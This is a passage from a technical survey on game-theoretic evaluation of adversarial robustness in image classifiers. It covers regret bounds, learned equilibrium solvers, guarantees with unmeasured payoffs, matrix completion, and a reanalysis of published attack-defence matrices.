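One of these quantities is Nash regret, the amount by which the defender's total payoff over T rounds falls short of T times the game's value. It suits a deployed defender who is still learning the matrix, because every misclassified image is a real loss. An evaluator in a laboratory loses only computing time when an attack succeeds, and cares about the final mixtures and value.

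Low Nash regret doesn't guarantee good mixtures, since even the coin-tossing players of the first section get a payoff close to the game's value. To get from regret to duality gap, the proof above needs external regret, which can't be smaller than Nash regret. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff show that no algorithm can keep external regret within a power of log T against every opponent, even on 2 × 2 matrices with large gaps between the cells, but that this is possible for Nash regret.

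The standard methods all have Nash regret of order √T on some easy 2 × 2 games: multiplicative weights, repeatedly playing the equilibrium of the estimated matrix, and an optimistic method that adds a confidence margin to every cell. For multiplicative weights, Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff use a game in which the opponent's optimal strategy is to play both columns with equal probability. The opponent shifts this mixture by 1/(100√T), which is too little for such a learner to detect in T rounds, and a learner who keeps playing both rows equally then loses √T/400 in total. Their own algorithm also uses the opponent's observed moves and keeps Nash regret to the order of log² T. It works for any matrix if each round reveals a noisy copy of the whole matrix, but under bandit feedback it works only for 2 × 2 games.

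*Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) extends this to every finite matrix. The learner stays close to an estimated equilibrium but shifts its mixture slightly in response to the opponent's moves. If the opponent keeps favouring some columns, these shifts earn more than the game's value, and the surplus offsets the errors in the estimates. The regret bound is C log² T, where C may depend on the matrix in any way, so a defender can't use it to work out how many rounds must pass before the method beats one with regret √T. The guarantee also requires the learner to see which strategy the opponent played. Without that information, regret of order √T is unavoidable even over a small family of 2 × 2 games. A deployed classifier sees an altered image but not the attack that produced it, so the guarantee would often not apply to real defenders.

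Such a method would not estimate the game's value any faster either, because the standard error of an average of T noisy outcomes still shrinks as 1/√T.

Results for algorithms that control both players are more relevant to evaluation. *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) analyses an algorithm that tries every pair equally often and then commits to the equilibrium of the estimated matrix. A second version drops pairs that are unlikely to be close to an equilibrium, and its regret grows like log(TΔ²)/Δ, where Δ measures how far the non-equilibrium pairs are from being stable. Both versions look only for pure equilibria, which do not exist in the running example or in any matrix where each defence fails against an attack made for it but resists the others.

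*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Abe, Ariu and Wang, 2026) covers mixed equilibria. Its method first reads every cell once. Each round then draws a random matrix that is plausible given the readings so far, solves it, plays the resulting mixtures and records one outcome. If the true equilibrium is unique, the duality gaps of all T rounds add up to the order of √T in expectation, or log T if the equilibrium is pure. The bound also applies to the final estimate, because the duality gap is a convex function of the two mixtures. The gap of their averages over the run is therefore at most the total divided by T, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

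They also find the exact constant in front of √T, which depends only on the equilibrium mixtures and the noise. For the running example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each outcome, the constant is 2.33. Reaching an average gap of 0.05 then takes about 2,200 rounds of one outcome each, compared with roughly 80,000 outcomes under the bound for the sampled solver. The comparison favours Thompson sampling, because its figure is a long-run expectation and the other is a 95% guarantee for a finite run. The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise of known size, while robust accuracy is computed from outcomes of 0 or 1. Still, a method that concentrates its readings on the cells the equilibrium uses will probably need far fewer than the worst-case bounds suggest. Abe and colleagues report a bound of about T^(3/4) for the similar method of Xiang and colleagues. This bound is weaker, but it allows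 several equilibria.

### Neural networks that solve a game in one pass

Another fast method is to train a neural network on many games to map a new payoff table directly to an equilibrium. *Turbocharging Solution Concepts* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a network, called the Neural Equilibrium Solver. Training needs no solved examples, because the network learns from random payoff tables by reducing a loss that is lowest at the desired equilibrium. The architecture ensures that reordering the strategies in the table reorders the answer in the same way.

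The network computes coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator may coordinate the players' moves. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's marginal distribution in such an equilibrium is an optimal mixed strategy. A conventional solver took about 0.05 seconds per game, while the network solved a batch of 4,096 games in 0.0025 seconds, about 80,000 times faster per game. The network needs the complete matrix as input, so it reduces computation but not the number of measurements. An evaluator with one matrix gains little from it, because a linear program is already fast enough. It might help with a bootstrap that solves thousands of resampled matrices.

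The networks were accurate on games like those they were trained on, but their accuracy on other games was unpredictable. Networks trained on games of the matching size had an average equilibrium gap between 0.016 and 0.029 for sizes from 4 × 4 to 64 × 64, on a scale where payoffs have unit variance. Marris and colleagues also tested a network trained only on 8 × 8 games at other sizes. It had no measurable gap on larger games, but on 4 × 4 games its gap was 4.44, four times that of a solver that plays every combination equally often. Removing a few defences from a table could therefore make an accurate solver useless without any warning to the evaluator.

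*NfgTransformer* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) uses an attention-based network that represents each strategy by a vector and refines the vectors over several rounds. On random two-player games with 16 strategies each, the largest version had an average gap of 0.031, compared with 0.083 for the earlier network. With 64 strategies each, the gaps were 0.050 and 0.164. The cells of the running example have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, so on that scale a gap of 0.031 is roughly 0.7 points of accuracy, which is smaller than the sampling error of most measured cells.

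Unlike the earlier solver, this network can also take an incomplete table. It masks the unobserved cells so that they have no effect on the strategy vectors, and then predicts their payoffs from those vectors. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial win-rate tables in which each strategy has two hidden vectors, u and v, of length Z, and strategy i beats strategy j with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(uᵢ·vⱼ − uⱼ·vᵢ))).

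With Z = 1, the network recovered the hidden cells almost perfectly from 10% of the table, and its error was about a tenth of the next-best method's. With Z = 8, it still beat the other methods, but its error grew as the share of observed cells fell.

These predictions work because two short vectors per strategy determine the whole table and the network trained on tables of the same kind. In a table without such structure, the observed payoffs carry no information about the missing ones, so no network could predict them. The test tables were also symmetric, with the same strategies on both sides, whereas in an adversarial robustness matrix one side has attacks and the other has defences. Many attacks are similar, so a measured matrix may well have a simple structure, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

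Neither network has a worst-case guarantee. Marris, Liu and their colleagues report averages over test games, so either network could fail badly on a particular matrix. *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* (Duan, Ma and Deng, 2023) proves a bound for learned solvers. It limits the expected exploitability on new games from the training distribution, given the exploitability on the training games and the richness of the class of networks. The bound is tighter for networks whose output is reordered in the same way as the matrix's rows and columns, because their class is smaller. An attack-defence matrix doesn't come from a known distribution, and even if it did, low expected exploitability would still allow high exploitability on the evaluator's matrix.

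Duan and colleagues also show that these networks can't find all equilibria of some games and may miss those with the highest total payoff. This does no harm in a zero-sum game, because all equilibria have the same value. For example, if two attacks are identical, such a network must give them equal probability, and that split is as good as any other.

The evaluator can check the network's answer by computing its duality gap. If the mixtures use three defences and three attacks of a 100 × 100 matrix, perhaps after dropping negligible probabilities, reading those three rows and three columns gives the exact gap from 591 cells. If the cells are noisy, the evaluator can instead use the split-sample interval on a fresh set of test images. The check works equally well for mixtures from an informed guess or from fictitious play stopped early, so a result can have a guarantee even when the method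 that produced it has none.

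## Guarantees when some payoffs are never measured

A solver that samples as it runs can measure any cell, but an evaluator working from published results often can't, since few papers report results for every defence against every attack. We therefore assume that a fixed set of cells has been measured and the rest are blank, and we start by treating the measured values as exact.

### An interval that needs no model

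Robust accuracy lies between 0% and 100%. Let L be the matrix with every blank filled with 0%, and H the matrix with every blank filled with 100%. The true matrix M is nowhere below L and nowhere above H, and its value obeys the same order:

v(L) ≤ v(M) ≤ v(H).

The first inequality holds because a defender's mixture that is optimal for L guarantees at least v(L) against every attack in L, and at least as much in M, where no cell is lower. The same argument with M and H gives the second inequality. *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers* (2026) lists this monotonicity among the elementary properties of matrix games, and *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) proves a similar interval for zero-sum games played over several stages.

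Here is the interval for the running example, whose true value is 53.3%, when one of its four cells is blank.

| Blank cell | True payoff | Value with 0% | Value with 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 against A1 | 20% | 50.9% | 70.0% |
| D1 against A2 | 70% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| D2 against A1 | 80% | 20.0% | 56.4% |
| D2 against A2 | 40% | 43.1% | 80.0% |

If one of four payoffs is unmeasured, the game's value can lie anywhere in an interval as wide as 37 percentage points. A better calculation can't narrow the interval, because the value changes continuously with the missing payoff, so each value in the interval results from some payoff between 0% and 100%.

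Extra knowledge about the blank narrows the interval. Suppose the blank is D2's robust accuracy against A1. D2's clean accuracy is an upper limit, because under the usual definition an image misclassified before any attack counts as a failure. D2's measured accuracy against an ensemble attack that includes A1 is a lower limit, because A1 alone can't do more damage than the ensemble. If these limits are 90% and 35%, the interval shrinks from 20.0–56.4% to 35.0–55.0%. If the measured cells are noisy, both ends of the interval move outwards by the largest error in a measured cell.

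### Mixtures with a guarantee

The two filled matrices also give each side a strategy. *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) has the defender play an optimal mixture for L and the attacker an optimal mixture for H, so each side assumes the worst about the unmeasured payoffs. Whatever the true values are, the defender then gets at least v(L) and the attacker concedes at most v(H), so the duality gap of this pair of strategies is at most v(H) − v(L).

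When D2 against A1 is unmeasured, the cautious defender always plays D1, which keeps at least 20%. The attacker plays A1 with probability 3/11, which limits both defences to at most 56.4%. The guaranteed gap is 36.4 points, and the true gap is the same in this example.

Zhang and Sandholm use the opposite pair to decide what to measure next. The defender now plays an optimal mixture p⁺ for H, and the attacker an optimal mixture q⁺ for L, so that each side hopes for the best. In H, p⁺ keeps at least v(H) against q⁺. In L, no defence keeps more than v(L) against q⁺. Subtracting gives

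v(H) − v(L) ≤ (p⁺)ᵀ(H − L)q⁺.

The matrix H − L is 1 in blank cells and 0 elsewhere, so the right side is the probability that the optimistic pair selects a blank cell. If that probability is zero, the interval shrinks to a single point, which is the exact value. Otherwise, the evaluator measures the blank cells that the two mixtures select with positive probability, solves both matrices again and repeats.

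Zhang and Sandholm developed this method for game trees, and in their tests on bidding, search and poker games it explored between 1% and 29% of each tree. It may save much less in a matrix. When Lanier and colleagues used optimistic filling inside the solver on 21 × 21 games, the solver had to measure at least 90% of the cells. Every blank looked ideal until the solver measured it, so the solver kept moving on to the next blank.

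Theory doesn't guarantee that we can measure fewer payoffs in games of ordinary size either. Every k × k game has an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses on the order of log k / ε² strategies, so proving an approximate equilibrium requires only the payoffs in those rows and columns. But for k = 100 and ε = 0.05, log k / ε² is about 1,800 if we ignore constants, far more than the 100 strategies available.

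### Strategies that can be ruled in or out

An evaluator may care more about which defences are worth keeping than about the value of the game. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (Brill, Freeman and Conitzer, 2021) defines a possible equilibrium action as a strategy that has positive probability in an equilibrium for some way of filling in the unmeasured payoffs. The strategy is a necessary equilibrium action if this holds for every way of filling them in.

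It is tempting to solve L and H and call a strategy necessary if it appears in both solutions. That test fails even with one blank. Let x be the unknown accuracy of D2 against A1:

- If x is below 20%, D1 is better than D2 against both attacks, and the defender always plays D1.
- If x is between 20% and 40%, the attacker always plays A1 and the defender always plays D2.
- If x is above 40%, both players mix.

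D1 is in the equilibrium at x = 0% and x = 100% but not at x = 30%, so it is only a possible action, as are D2 and A2. A1 is the only necessary action. Making D2 stronger can bring D1 into the equilibrium, because the attacker then turns to A2, and D1 is the defence that resists A2. Brill and colleagues give a similar example, in which improving one row brings the other row into the equilibrium.

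The problem is computationally hard when there are many blanks. Brill and colleagues prove that deciding whether a strategy is possible is NP-complete and that deciding whether it is necessary is coNP-complete. Their proof for necessary strategies encodes the set-cover problem, which is to decide whether a given number of sets can cover a list of items. Each set has a blank with two permitted payoffs, one of which selects the set. A particular row then stays out of the equilibrium only if the selected sets cover every item. Trying every filling is impractical. For 1,000 test images, each cell can take 1,001 values, so ten blanks have about 10³⁰ fillings.

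Dominance can rule out a defence without further measurement if some mixture of other defences beats it in every column, even with the mixture's blanks set to 0% and the defence's set to 100%. But if the only known bounds on the blanks are 0% and 100%, this test never rules out a strategy that has a blank of its own. A defence, for example, might score 100% in that cell, which no mixture can beat.

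Sometimes a direct look at the equilibrium does better. Add the weak attack A3 and the defence D3 from earlier sections, and leave their meeting blank:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| D2 | 80% | 40% | 90% |
| D3 | 30% | 60% | blank |

Dominance can't exclude A3, because A3 might reduce D3 to 0%. But the old mixtures of D1 with D2 and A1 with A2 are still an equilibrium, whatever the unmeasured payoff of D3 against A3 is. The equilibrium value is 53.3%, while D3 keeps only 50% against the attacker's mixture and A3 leaves the defender's mixture at 90%. Neither of these last two figures depends on the missing payoff. Either player would do strictly worse by switching, so D3 and A3 appear in no equilibrium.

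### Weighting errors by the opponent's mixture

Evaluators often predict the missing payoffs and solve the completed matrix. The 2τ bound from the section on test samples is not very informative here, because one badly predicted cell makes τ large even if neither player uses that cell. Lanier and colleagues address this in their September 2026 preprint, which covers general-sum games. Their Lemma 1 weights each prediction error by how often the opponent plays the corresponding strategy.

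Let M̂ be the completed matrix, (p̂, q̂) an equilibrium of it, and Δ = M̂ − M the matrix of errors, which is positive where the estimate is too high. For any defence i,

(Mq̂)ᵢ = (M̂q̂)ᵢ − (Δq̂)ᵢ ≤ p̂ᵀM̂q̂ − (Δq̂)ᵢ = p̂ᵀMq̂ + p̂ᵀΔq̂ − (Δq̂)ᵢ.

The inequality holds because no defence beats p̂ in the completed game. Moving p̂ᵀMq̂ to the left and taking the best defence gives

defender's regret ≤ max over i of (−Δq̂)ᵢ + p̂ᵀΔq̂.

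The defender can be hurt only if the completed matrix understates an unused defence or overstates the defender's chosen mixture. Ignoring the signs of the errors loosens the bound to at most 2 max over i of (|Δ|q̂)ᵢ, and also ignoring the weights in q̂ returns it to 2τ.

The lemma treats each player's payoffs separately. In a zero-sum game the attacker's payoffs are the defender's with the sign reversed, so the attacker's regret is at most max over j of (p̂ᵀΔ)ⱼ − p̂ᵀΔq̂. When we add the two regrets, the term p̂ᵀΔq̂ cancels:

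duality gap ≤ max over i of (−Δq̂)ᵢ + max over j of (p̂ᵀΔ)ⱼ.

If a model predicts 10% for the blank cell in the three-by-three table and the true value is 90%, the 2τ bound is 160 points, which is uninformative because payoffs can differ by at most 100 points. The weighted bound is zero, because q̂ puts no probability on A3 and p̂ puts none on D3.

A prediction error in a column the attacker does use can cause regret. Suppose D3 against A2 had also been blank, with a prediction of 45% and a true payoff of 75%. The attacker plays A2 two thirds of the time, so the 30-point error has a weighted size of 20 points. The defender's actual regret is 6.7 points, since D3 would keep 60% against q̂. The unsigned form of the lemma allows 40 points, and the 2τ bound for this error alone allows 60.

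### Sampling error and prediction error

Theorem 1 in the preprint splits the weighted error into two parts. Let ζ be a limit on the sampling error of every measured cell, and β a limit on the error of every prediction. Let w(q̂) be the largest probability that q̂ places on blank cells in any one row, and w(p̂) the largest that p̂ places on blank cells in any one column. The weighted error in a row is then at most ζ + βw(q̂), and in a column at most ζ + βw(p̂). For exploitability, the theorem gives

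exploitability ≤ 2ζ + 2β max(w(p̂), w(q̂)),

plus any regret the solver left in the completed game. In the zero-sum case, the bound on the sum of the regrets becomes

duality gap ≤ 2ζ + β(w(p̂) + w(q̂)),

again plus whatever gap the solver left.

More test images reduce ζ but not β, which concerns cells that nobody has run, so Lanier and colleagues don't try to certify β in advance. The evaluator can, however, control w, which depends only on the mixtures and on which cells are blank. If D3 against A2 is blank, w(q̂) is 2/3 and w(p̂) is zero, so a prediction error of up to 30 points can add as much as 20 points to the gap.

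The preprint's formula for ζ gives a radius that is slightly too small. Lanier and colleagues want one radius that stays valid however many readings each cell receives, so that an evaluator can use earlier results to choose where to sample next. With Gaussian noise, however, a running average is certain to leave the printed radius eventually if sampling never stops. An evaluator who runs every chosen cell on the same fixed number of test images can instead use Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the whole matrix. This covers any choice of cells, including one based on earlier results. For a 21 × 21 matrix at 95% confidence, ζ is then 7.0 points with 1,000 images and 2.2 points with 10,000.

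### A certificate from measured cells

Since β is unknown, Theorem 1 can't tell an evaluator how good a particular pair of mixtures is. Corollary 1 replaces the unknown payoffs with their extremes. To bound the defender's regret, it assumes that every untested defence is perfect:

defender's regret ≤ max over i of (Hq̂)ᵢ − p̂ᵀM̂q̂ + 2ζ.

For the attacker in a zero-sum game, it assumes that every untested attack succeeds on every image:

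attacker's regret ≤ p̂ᵀM̂q̂ − min over j of (p̂ᵀL)ⱼ + 2ζ.

Both bounds contain p̂ᵀM̂q̂, the accuracy when the two mixtures are played against each other. Lanier and colleagues require measurements for the whole support block, meaning every cell whose defence and attack both have positive probability, because using predicted payoffs there could overstate this accuracy. They also give a version without this requirement, which is looser because it replaces unmeasured payoffs in this term with the lowest payoff.

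A zero-sum evaluator who only needs the duality gap can drop the condition at no cost, because the shared term cancels:

duality gap ≤ max over i of (Hq̂)ᵢ − min over j of (p̂ᵀL)ⱼ + 2ζ.

Apart from the noise term, this is the quantity that Zhang and Sandholm use. The pessimistic pair attains its minimum over all pairs of mixtures, v(H) − v(L) + 2ζ. So no other pair can have a better certificate from the same cells, though another pair may well be closer to equilibrium.

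Suppose the cell for D2 against A1 is blank again, and a model predicts 70% for it, close to the true 80%. In the completed matrix, the defender plays D1 with probability 3/8, and the attacker plays A1 with the same probability. Ignoring noise, the true duality gap of these mixtures is only 3.8 points, but their certificate is 55 points. For the pessimistic pair, the true gap and the certificate are both 36.4 points. The prediction led to much better play, but the evaluator could not have known this from the measured cells.

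### How many cells are enough

The certificate becomes useful when w(p̂) and w(q̂) are both zero. According to Corollary 2, this happens once the evaluator has run every defence against each attack in the support of q̂, and every attack against each defence in the support of p̂. Predictions in the remaining cells can't affect either player's regret, however wrong they are. If the supports contain s_D defences and s_A attacks, the number of cells in an m × n matrix is

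m s_A + n s_D − s_D s_A.

The last term subtracts the support block because the first two terms both count it. With 21 strategies per side, supports of size 2 need 42 + 42 − 4 = 80 of the 441 cells. Supports of size 5 need 185, and supports of size 12 need 360.

The previous section used the same rows and columns to check a neural network's answer, and Lanier and colleagues acknowledge that the principle is well established. The corollary adds the general count for mixed strategies and shows that the solver can use predictions for all other payoffs.

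The supports aren't known in advance, so the evaluator has to find them by repetition:

1. Predict the blanks and solve the completed matrix.
2. Measure every blank in the rows and columns that the solution uses.
3. Solve again, and stop if the new solution uses no row or column with a blank.

Every round that doesn't end the procedure completes at least one more row or column, so there are at most m + n rounds. In the three-by-three example, suppose the evaluator starts with only D1 and D2 against A1 and A2, and the model predicts that D3 and A3 are useless. The second step measures four more cells. If D3 keeps 60% against A2, the solution doesn't change and the procedure stops with D3 against A3 still blank. If D3 keeps 75%, it replaces D1 in the equilibrium, and the evaluator has to run it against A3 as well.

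With exact payoffs, an evaluator who can stop has also solved the problem that was NP-hard in general. The solution is an equilibrium whatever the unmeasured payoffs are, so every strategy in its support is necessary. Any strategy that does strictly worse against the opponent's mixture is impossible. The hard instances are those where the evaluator can stop only after measuring most of the matrix.

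Measuring fewer cells reduces the total work but not the work per cell. To guarantee a duality gap of 5 points on a 21 × 21 matrix at 95% confidence, each measured cell needs about 7,800 images. With supports of size 2, that comes to 626,000 outcomes, compared with 3.4 million for the full matrix.

Attacks made for particular defences can remove the saving altogether. Suppose there are ten defences and ten attacks, and each attack reduces the defence it was made for to 20% but leaves the others at 70%. At equilibrium both players choose uniformly, and the value is 65%. Both supports contain all ten strategies, so the evaluator has to measure all 100 cells.

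### Why some measurement must ignore the predictions

An evaluator whose budget is too small to cover the supports has to choose cells by some score. Lanier and colleagues score each unmeasured cell by how much the estimated equilibrium uses it and how uncertain the model's prediction for it is. The model's input for each strategy is a fingerprint, a short summary of the strategy's behaviour on some probe inputs. For an attack, this could be the average and spread of its perturbations on 32 images.

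Theorem 2 relies on the fact that two attacks can have the same fingerprint but very different effects elsewhere. Suppose a deterministic rule chooses cells using only the fingerprints and the payoffs measured so far. It runs on a table in which two weak attacks share a fingerprint, and it never reads the column of one of them. If that attack is replaced with a strong one that has the same fingerprint, the rule has the same information at each step as before, so it reads the same cells. It therefore never finds the strong attack, and the model predicts that this attack is as weak as the other one.

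Lanier and colleagues conclude that some measurements must be random, and by default they choose 15% of cells at random. Their proof hides a strong attack in a column that a deterministic rule never measures. Fearnley and Savani's deterministic lower bound also hides a strong attack, but not in a wholly unmeasured column. Lanier and colleagues state their theorem for every budget smaller than the full matrix, and their proof adds strategies to the table if necessary until a column is left unmeasured. The claim is too broad for a table of fixed size, because a rule can measure one cell in every column and still leave most of the matrix blank. The coverage procedure above also needs no random draws, since it runs every attack against the defences in use.

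Measuring a few random cells gives only modest protection. In a 21 × 21 matrix, 22 random cells (5%) miss a given attack entirely about a third of the time. If only 15% of the 22 are chosen at random, the random ones miss it about 85% of the time. If the attack is strong against just one defence, even 22 random cells miss that cell 95% of the time.

### What completion methods assume

Methods for predicting blanks need the measured cells to carry information about the others. The most common assumption is low rank. In a matrix of rank r, each defence and each attack can be described by r numbers, and each payoff is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers. With rank one, each defence has a general strength and each attack a general weakness, and multiplying them gives the accuracy. Du, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating α-Rank from A Few Entries with Low Rank Matrix Completion*,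 justify the assumption on the grounds that agents with similar skills may achieve similar payoffs. Their method needs on the order of nr log n measured cells when each side has n strategies, which is about 1,400 of 10,000 for n = 100 and r = 3, ignoring constants. They aim to estimate an evolutionary ranking called α-Rank, so a result that is accurate by their standard needn't have low exploitability.

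The low-rank assumption is partly plausible for robustness. Many attacks are variants of PGD, and an evaluator who has run nine variants against a defence can probably guess the result of the tenth. But the assumption fails in the running example. If the cell for D1 against A1 is blank, a rank-one matrix requires its accuracy to be 70% × 80% / 40% = 140%. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) considers applying low rank to the odds or their logarithms instead, which keeps predictions below 100%. A rank-one matrix of odds gives 14 to 1, or 93%. The true accuracy is 20%, because A1 was computed against D1. This can't be inferred from the other three cells, which show that D1 does well against A2 and that D2 does well against A1.

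Completion theorems add conditions that rule out such cases. *Active Algorithms For Preference Learning Problems with Multiple Populations* (2016) cites the standard result that the number of randomly sampled cells needed to recover a matrix exactly grows with its rank and coherence. Coherence measures how concentrated the matrix's pattern is in a few rows or columns. A matrix of zeros with a single 1 has rank one but the highest possible coherence, and any sample that misses the 1 contains only zeros.

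The measured cells must also be a fair sample of the matrix. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* (2026) assumes that a player observes each payoff independently with the same probability. Published robustness results don't meet this assumption, because popular attacks appear in nearly every paper while an attack made for one defence may appear only once. *Entry-Specific Bounds for Low-Rank Matrix Completion under Highly Non-Uniform Sampling* (Xi, Yu and Chen, 2024) bounds the error separately for each cell when cells have very unequal chances of being observed. These bounds suit a table of published results better, though they still require the matrix to have low rank.

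Methods that weaken the low-rank assumption can still miss an unusual pairing of attack and defence. Xu and Yuan (2021), in *On Recovering the Best Rank-r Approximation from Few Entries*, show that a few entries can be enough to estimate the best low-rank approximation of a matrix that is itself far from low rank. However, that approximation may leave out a single exceptional cell. *Low-Rank Payoffs and Limit Uniqueness in Global Games* adds occasional large deviations to its low-rank model, but treats them as corruption to be removed, whereas a large deviation in an attack-defence matrix may be the attack that works.

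Learned predictors assume that strategies with similar descriptions have similar payoffs, rather than that the payoff matrix has low rank. Lanier and colleagues train several small networks on the fingerprints and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But networks trained on the same misleading fingerprints may agree on a wrong answer, so this sign can be absent when the prediction is wrong. In some of their experiments, each strategy has only an identity tag, so the model learns how good each defence and each attack is in general but nothing about particular pairs.

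In the game with ten matched attacks, one such mistake can lower the guarantee from 65% to 20%. Suppose the only blank is D1 against the attack made for it. All the other payoffs in that row and column are 70%, so a least-squares model with one effect per row and one per column predicts about 76%. D1 now seems to have no weakness, so the solver plays it all the time for an apparent guarantee of 70%, but the real guarantee is 20%. If the evaluator fills the blank with 0% instead, the solver plays D1 about 7% of the time and guarantees 64.9%. Measuring that one missing payoff would also have exposed the error.

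## Experiments that solved measured attack-defence matrices

In 2022 Rathbun and colleagues measured complete attack-defence matrices for two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and published every cell, so anyone can solve the matrices again to check the results. Later experiments set up similar games for transfer attacks from public models (2023), medical images (2024) and the exits of a single network (2025).

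### Seven defences against 49 attacks

The CIFAR-10 defender chooses among seven systems. BaRT-1 applies one random transformation to each image before classifying it, and BaRT-5 applies five. Two others are a ResNet and a vision transformer trained on adversarial examples. Two more are spiking neural networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous values. The last, Trash is Treasure, uses one network to attack the incoming image and gives the result to a second network trained on such images.

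The attacker has 49 attacks, all with an l∞ limit of about 8/255. Seven target one defence each. They use a self-tuning version of PGD or, for the randomised defences, MIME, which averages its gradients over ten random draws. Another 21, one for each pair of defences, use MAGE, which combines the gradients of both. The other 21 use MAGE-D, a variant for systems that can reject suspicious images. If MAGE fails, MAGE-D takes a wrong label that one of the networks already gives and alters the image to make the other networks give that label too.

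Rathbun and colleagues ran the attacks on 1,000 test images. They used 800 to fill the matrix, solved it by linear programming, and scored the resulting mixture on the other 200. On those 200, the mixture kept at least 56.4% accuracy under every attack, compared with 45% for the best single defence and 51.6% for a uniform choice among all seven defences.

The published matrix appears to come from the 200 scoring images. Its cells are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 images, except those for MAGE-D, which are multiples of a whole point and suggest 100. The cells also reproduce the 51.6% exactly and the 56.4% to within rounding. Solving this matrix therefore gives the mixture that would have been best on the new images. We calculate that the game's value is 57.2%.

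| Defence | Worst case alone | Published mixture | Best mixture on the scoring images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT-1 | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| BaRT-5 | 17.0% | 23.6% | 24.0% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet | 45.0% | 36.5% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained vision transformer | 28.5% | 3.5% | 2.2% |
| Spiking network, transferred weights | 0.0% | 27.0% | 25.8% |
| Spiking network, trained directly | 1.0% | 9.4% | 10.1% |
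| Trash is Treasure | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |

On unseen images, the published mixture is less than a percentage point below the best possible guarantee. It uses a spiking network for more than a quarter of its draws, although some attacks reduce that network's accuracy to 0%. Those attacks have to target the spiking network. When the MAGE attack targets the ResNet and the vision transformer instead, for example, the spiking network's accuracy is 62.5% and the ResNet's is 52%.

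The attacker's mixture carried over less well. The published mixture uses MAGE-D against the ResNet and the vision transformer 62% of the time, whereas our solution uses MAGE against the same pair 67% of the time and never uses MAGE-D. On the scoring images, the vision transformer keeps 63.3% accuracy against the published attack mixture. The duality gap of the published pair of mixtures is therefore 6.8 points, of which the defender's mixture accounts for only 0.8. This makes the published solution less reliable for identifying the most important attacks than for choosing a good defence.

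Even the set of defences in the equilibrium mixture is uncertain. BaRT-1 has 57.1% accuracy against the best attack mixture, only 0.1 percentage points below the value of the game, and a sample of 200 images is too small to show whether it belongs in that set.

A score from 200 images has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The split-sample method from the section on test samples would put the true value between 56.5% and 63.3% before adding its 95% margins, which would widen the range by at least 13 points at each end. The lead over the best single defence is probably real, because it is more than 11 points and both scores come from the same images. The 4.7-point lead over uniform mixing is less certain.

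The 45% is itself uncertain, because Rathbun and colleagues elsewhere report 52% for the same ResNet under the same type of attack. The higher figure may come from their study of how attacks transfer, which used 1,000 images that every model classified correctly before the attack. But that selection should raise the other scores too, and the vision transformer's score is lower there, at 25% instead of 28.5%. With samples of 1,000 and 200 images, a gap of 7 points is about 1.8 standard errors, so chance may explain much of it. If 52% is more accurate, the mixture's advantage is smaller than it looks.

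### How many images the solver needed

Worst-case bounds suggest that 800 images are too few. For a matrix with 343 cells, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence only that every cell is within 7.7 percentage points of its true value. With 150 images, the bound grows to 17.8 points.

Rathbun and colleagues tested a larger game in which up to five networks vote on each image. They varied the number of images per attack and compared the accuracy predicted by the linear program with the accuracy on the 200 scoring images. The two differed by 1.73 points on average, and results were already reasonable with 150 images. This fits the small error of the plug-in value in the running example. Rathbun and colleagues leave open whether so few images would be enough for datasets with more classes.

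Running the seven defences on 22,400 attacked images and solving the largest game took a reported 2.9 hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Measuring the cells took nearly all of this time, while the linear program and the votes took about five minutes. The image count equals 28 attacks on 800 images each, so it seems to leave out MAGE-D. The reported time also doesn't appear to include the time to compute the perturbations.

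### The effect of six more attacks

The linear program for Tiny ImageNet probably included only ten of the 16 attacks in the published matrix, leaving out the six MAGE-D attacks. The defender has four systems: BaRT-1, BaRT-5, the vision transformer and Trash is Treasure. The description of the experiment counts only ten attacks, and the published attack mixture gives MAGE-D no weight, even though the MAGE-D attack against BaRT-5 and Trash is Treasure does more damage to all four systems than the mixture's most common attack.

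Against those ten attacks, the published defence mixture keeps at least 27.4% accuracy. The six MAGE-D attacks reduce this to 22.4%, the figure Rathbun and colleagues report. We also solved the 16-attack matrix and found a value of 23.2%, so a defender who knew about the extra attacks could have recovered less than one percentage point. Leaving out the MAGE-D attacks made the value of the game more than four points too high.

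The reported comparison with the best single defence is also uncertain, because Rathbun and colleagues give BaRT-5 a worst case of 11%, but its lowest entry in the published matrix is 14.5%.

### Votes and detectors

The best-known results of this experiment, 63% on CIFAR-10 and 24.5% on Tiny ImageNet, come from a larger game in which several networks can vote on the same image. Each defence strategy in this game is a group of networks with a voting rule. A "hard" vote counts the networks' labels, and a "soft" vote averages their probabilities. Seven networks form 127 groups, but the evaluator can store every network's output for every attacked image and compute the votes afterwards, without running each group.

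On CIFAR-10, soft voting in groups of up to four networks raised worst-case accuracy from 56.4% to 62.9%. Choosing uniformly among the same groups gave 54.3%. Larger groups brought no further improvement.

The summary of these results combines figures from different ensembles. It pairs the 63% with a clean accuracy of 96.2%, but in the detailed results that ensemble has a clean accuracy of 93.7%. The 96.2% belongs to a hard-voting ensemble with a worst case of 61.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ensemble with 24.5% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 63.5%, not 72.6%. A soft-voting ensemble with 24.2% robust and 73.0% clean accuracy would have been a fairer example, because it is nearly as robust and loses less clean accuracy.

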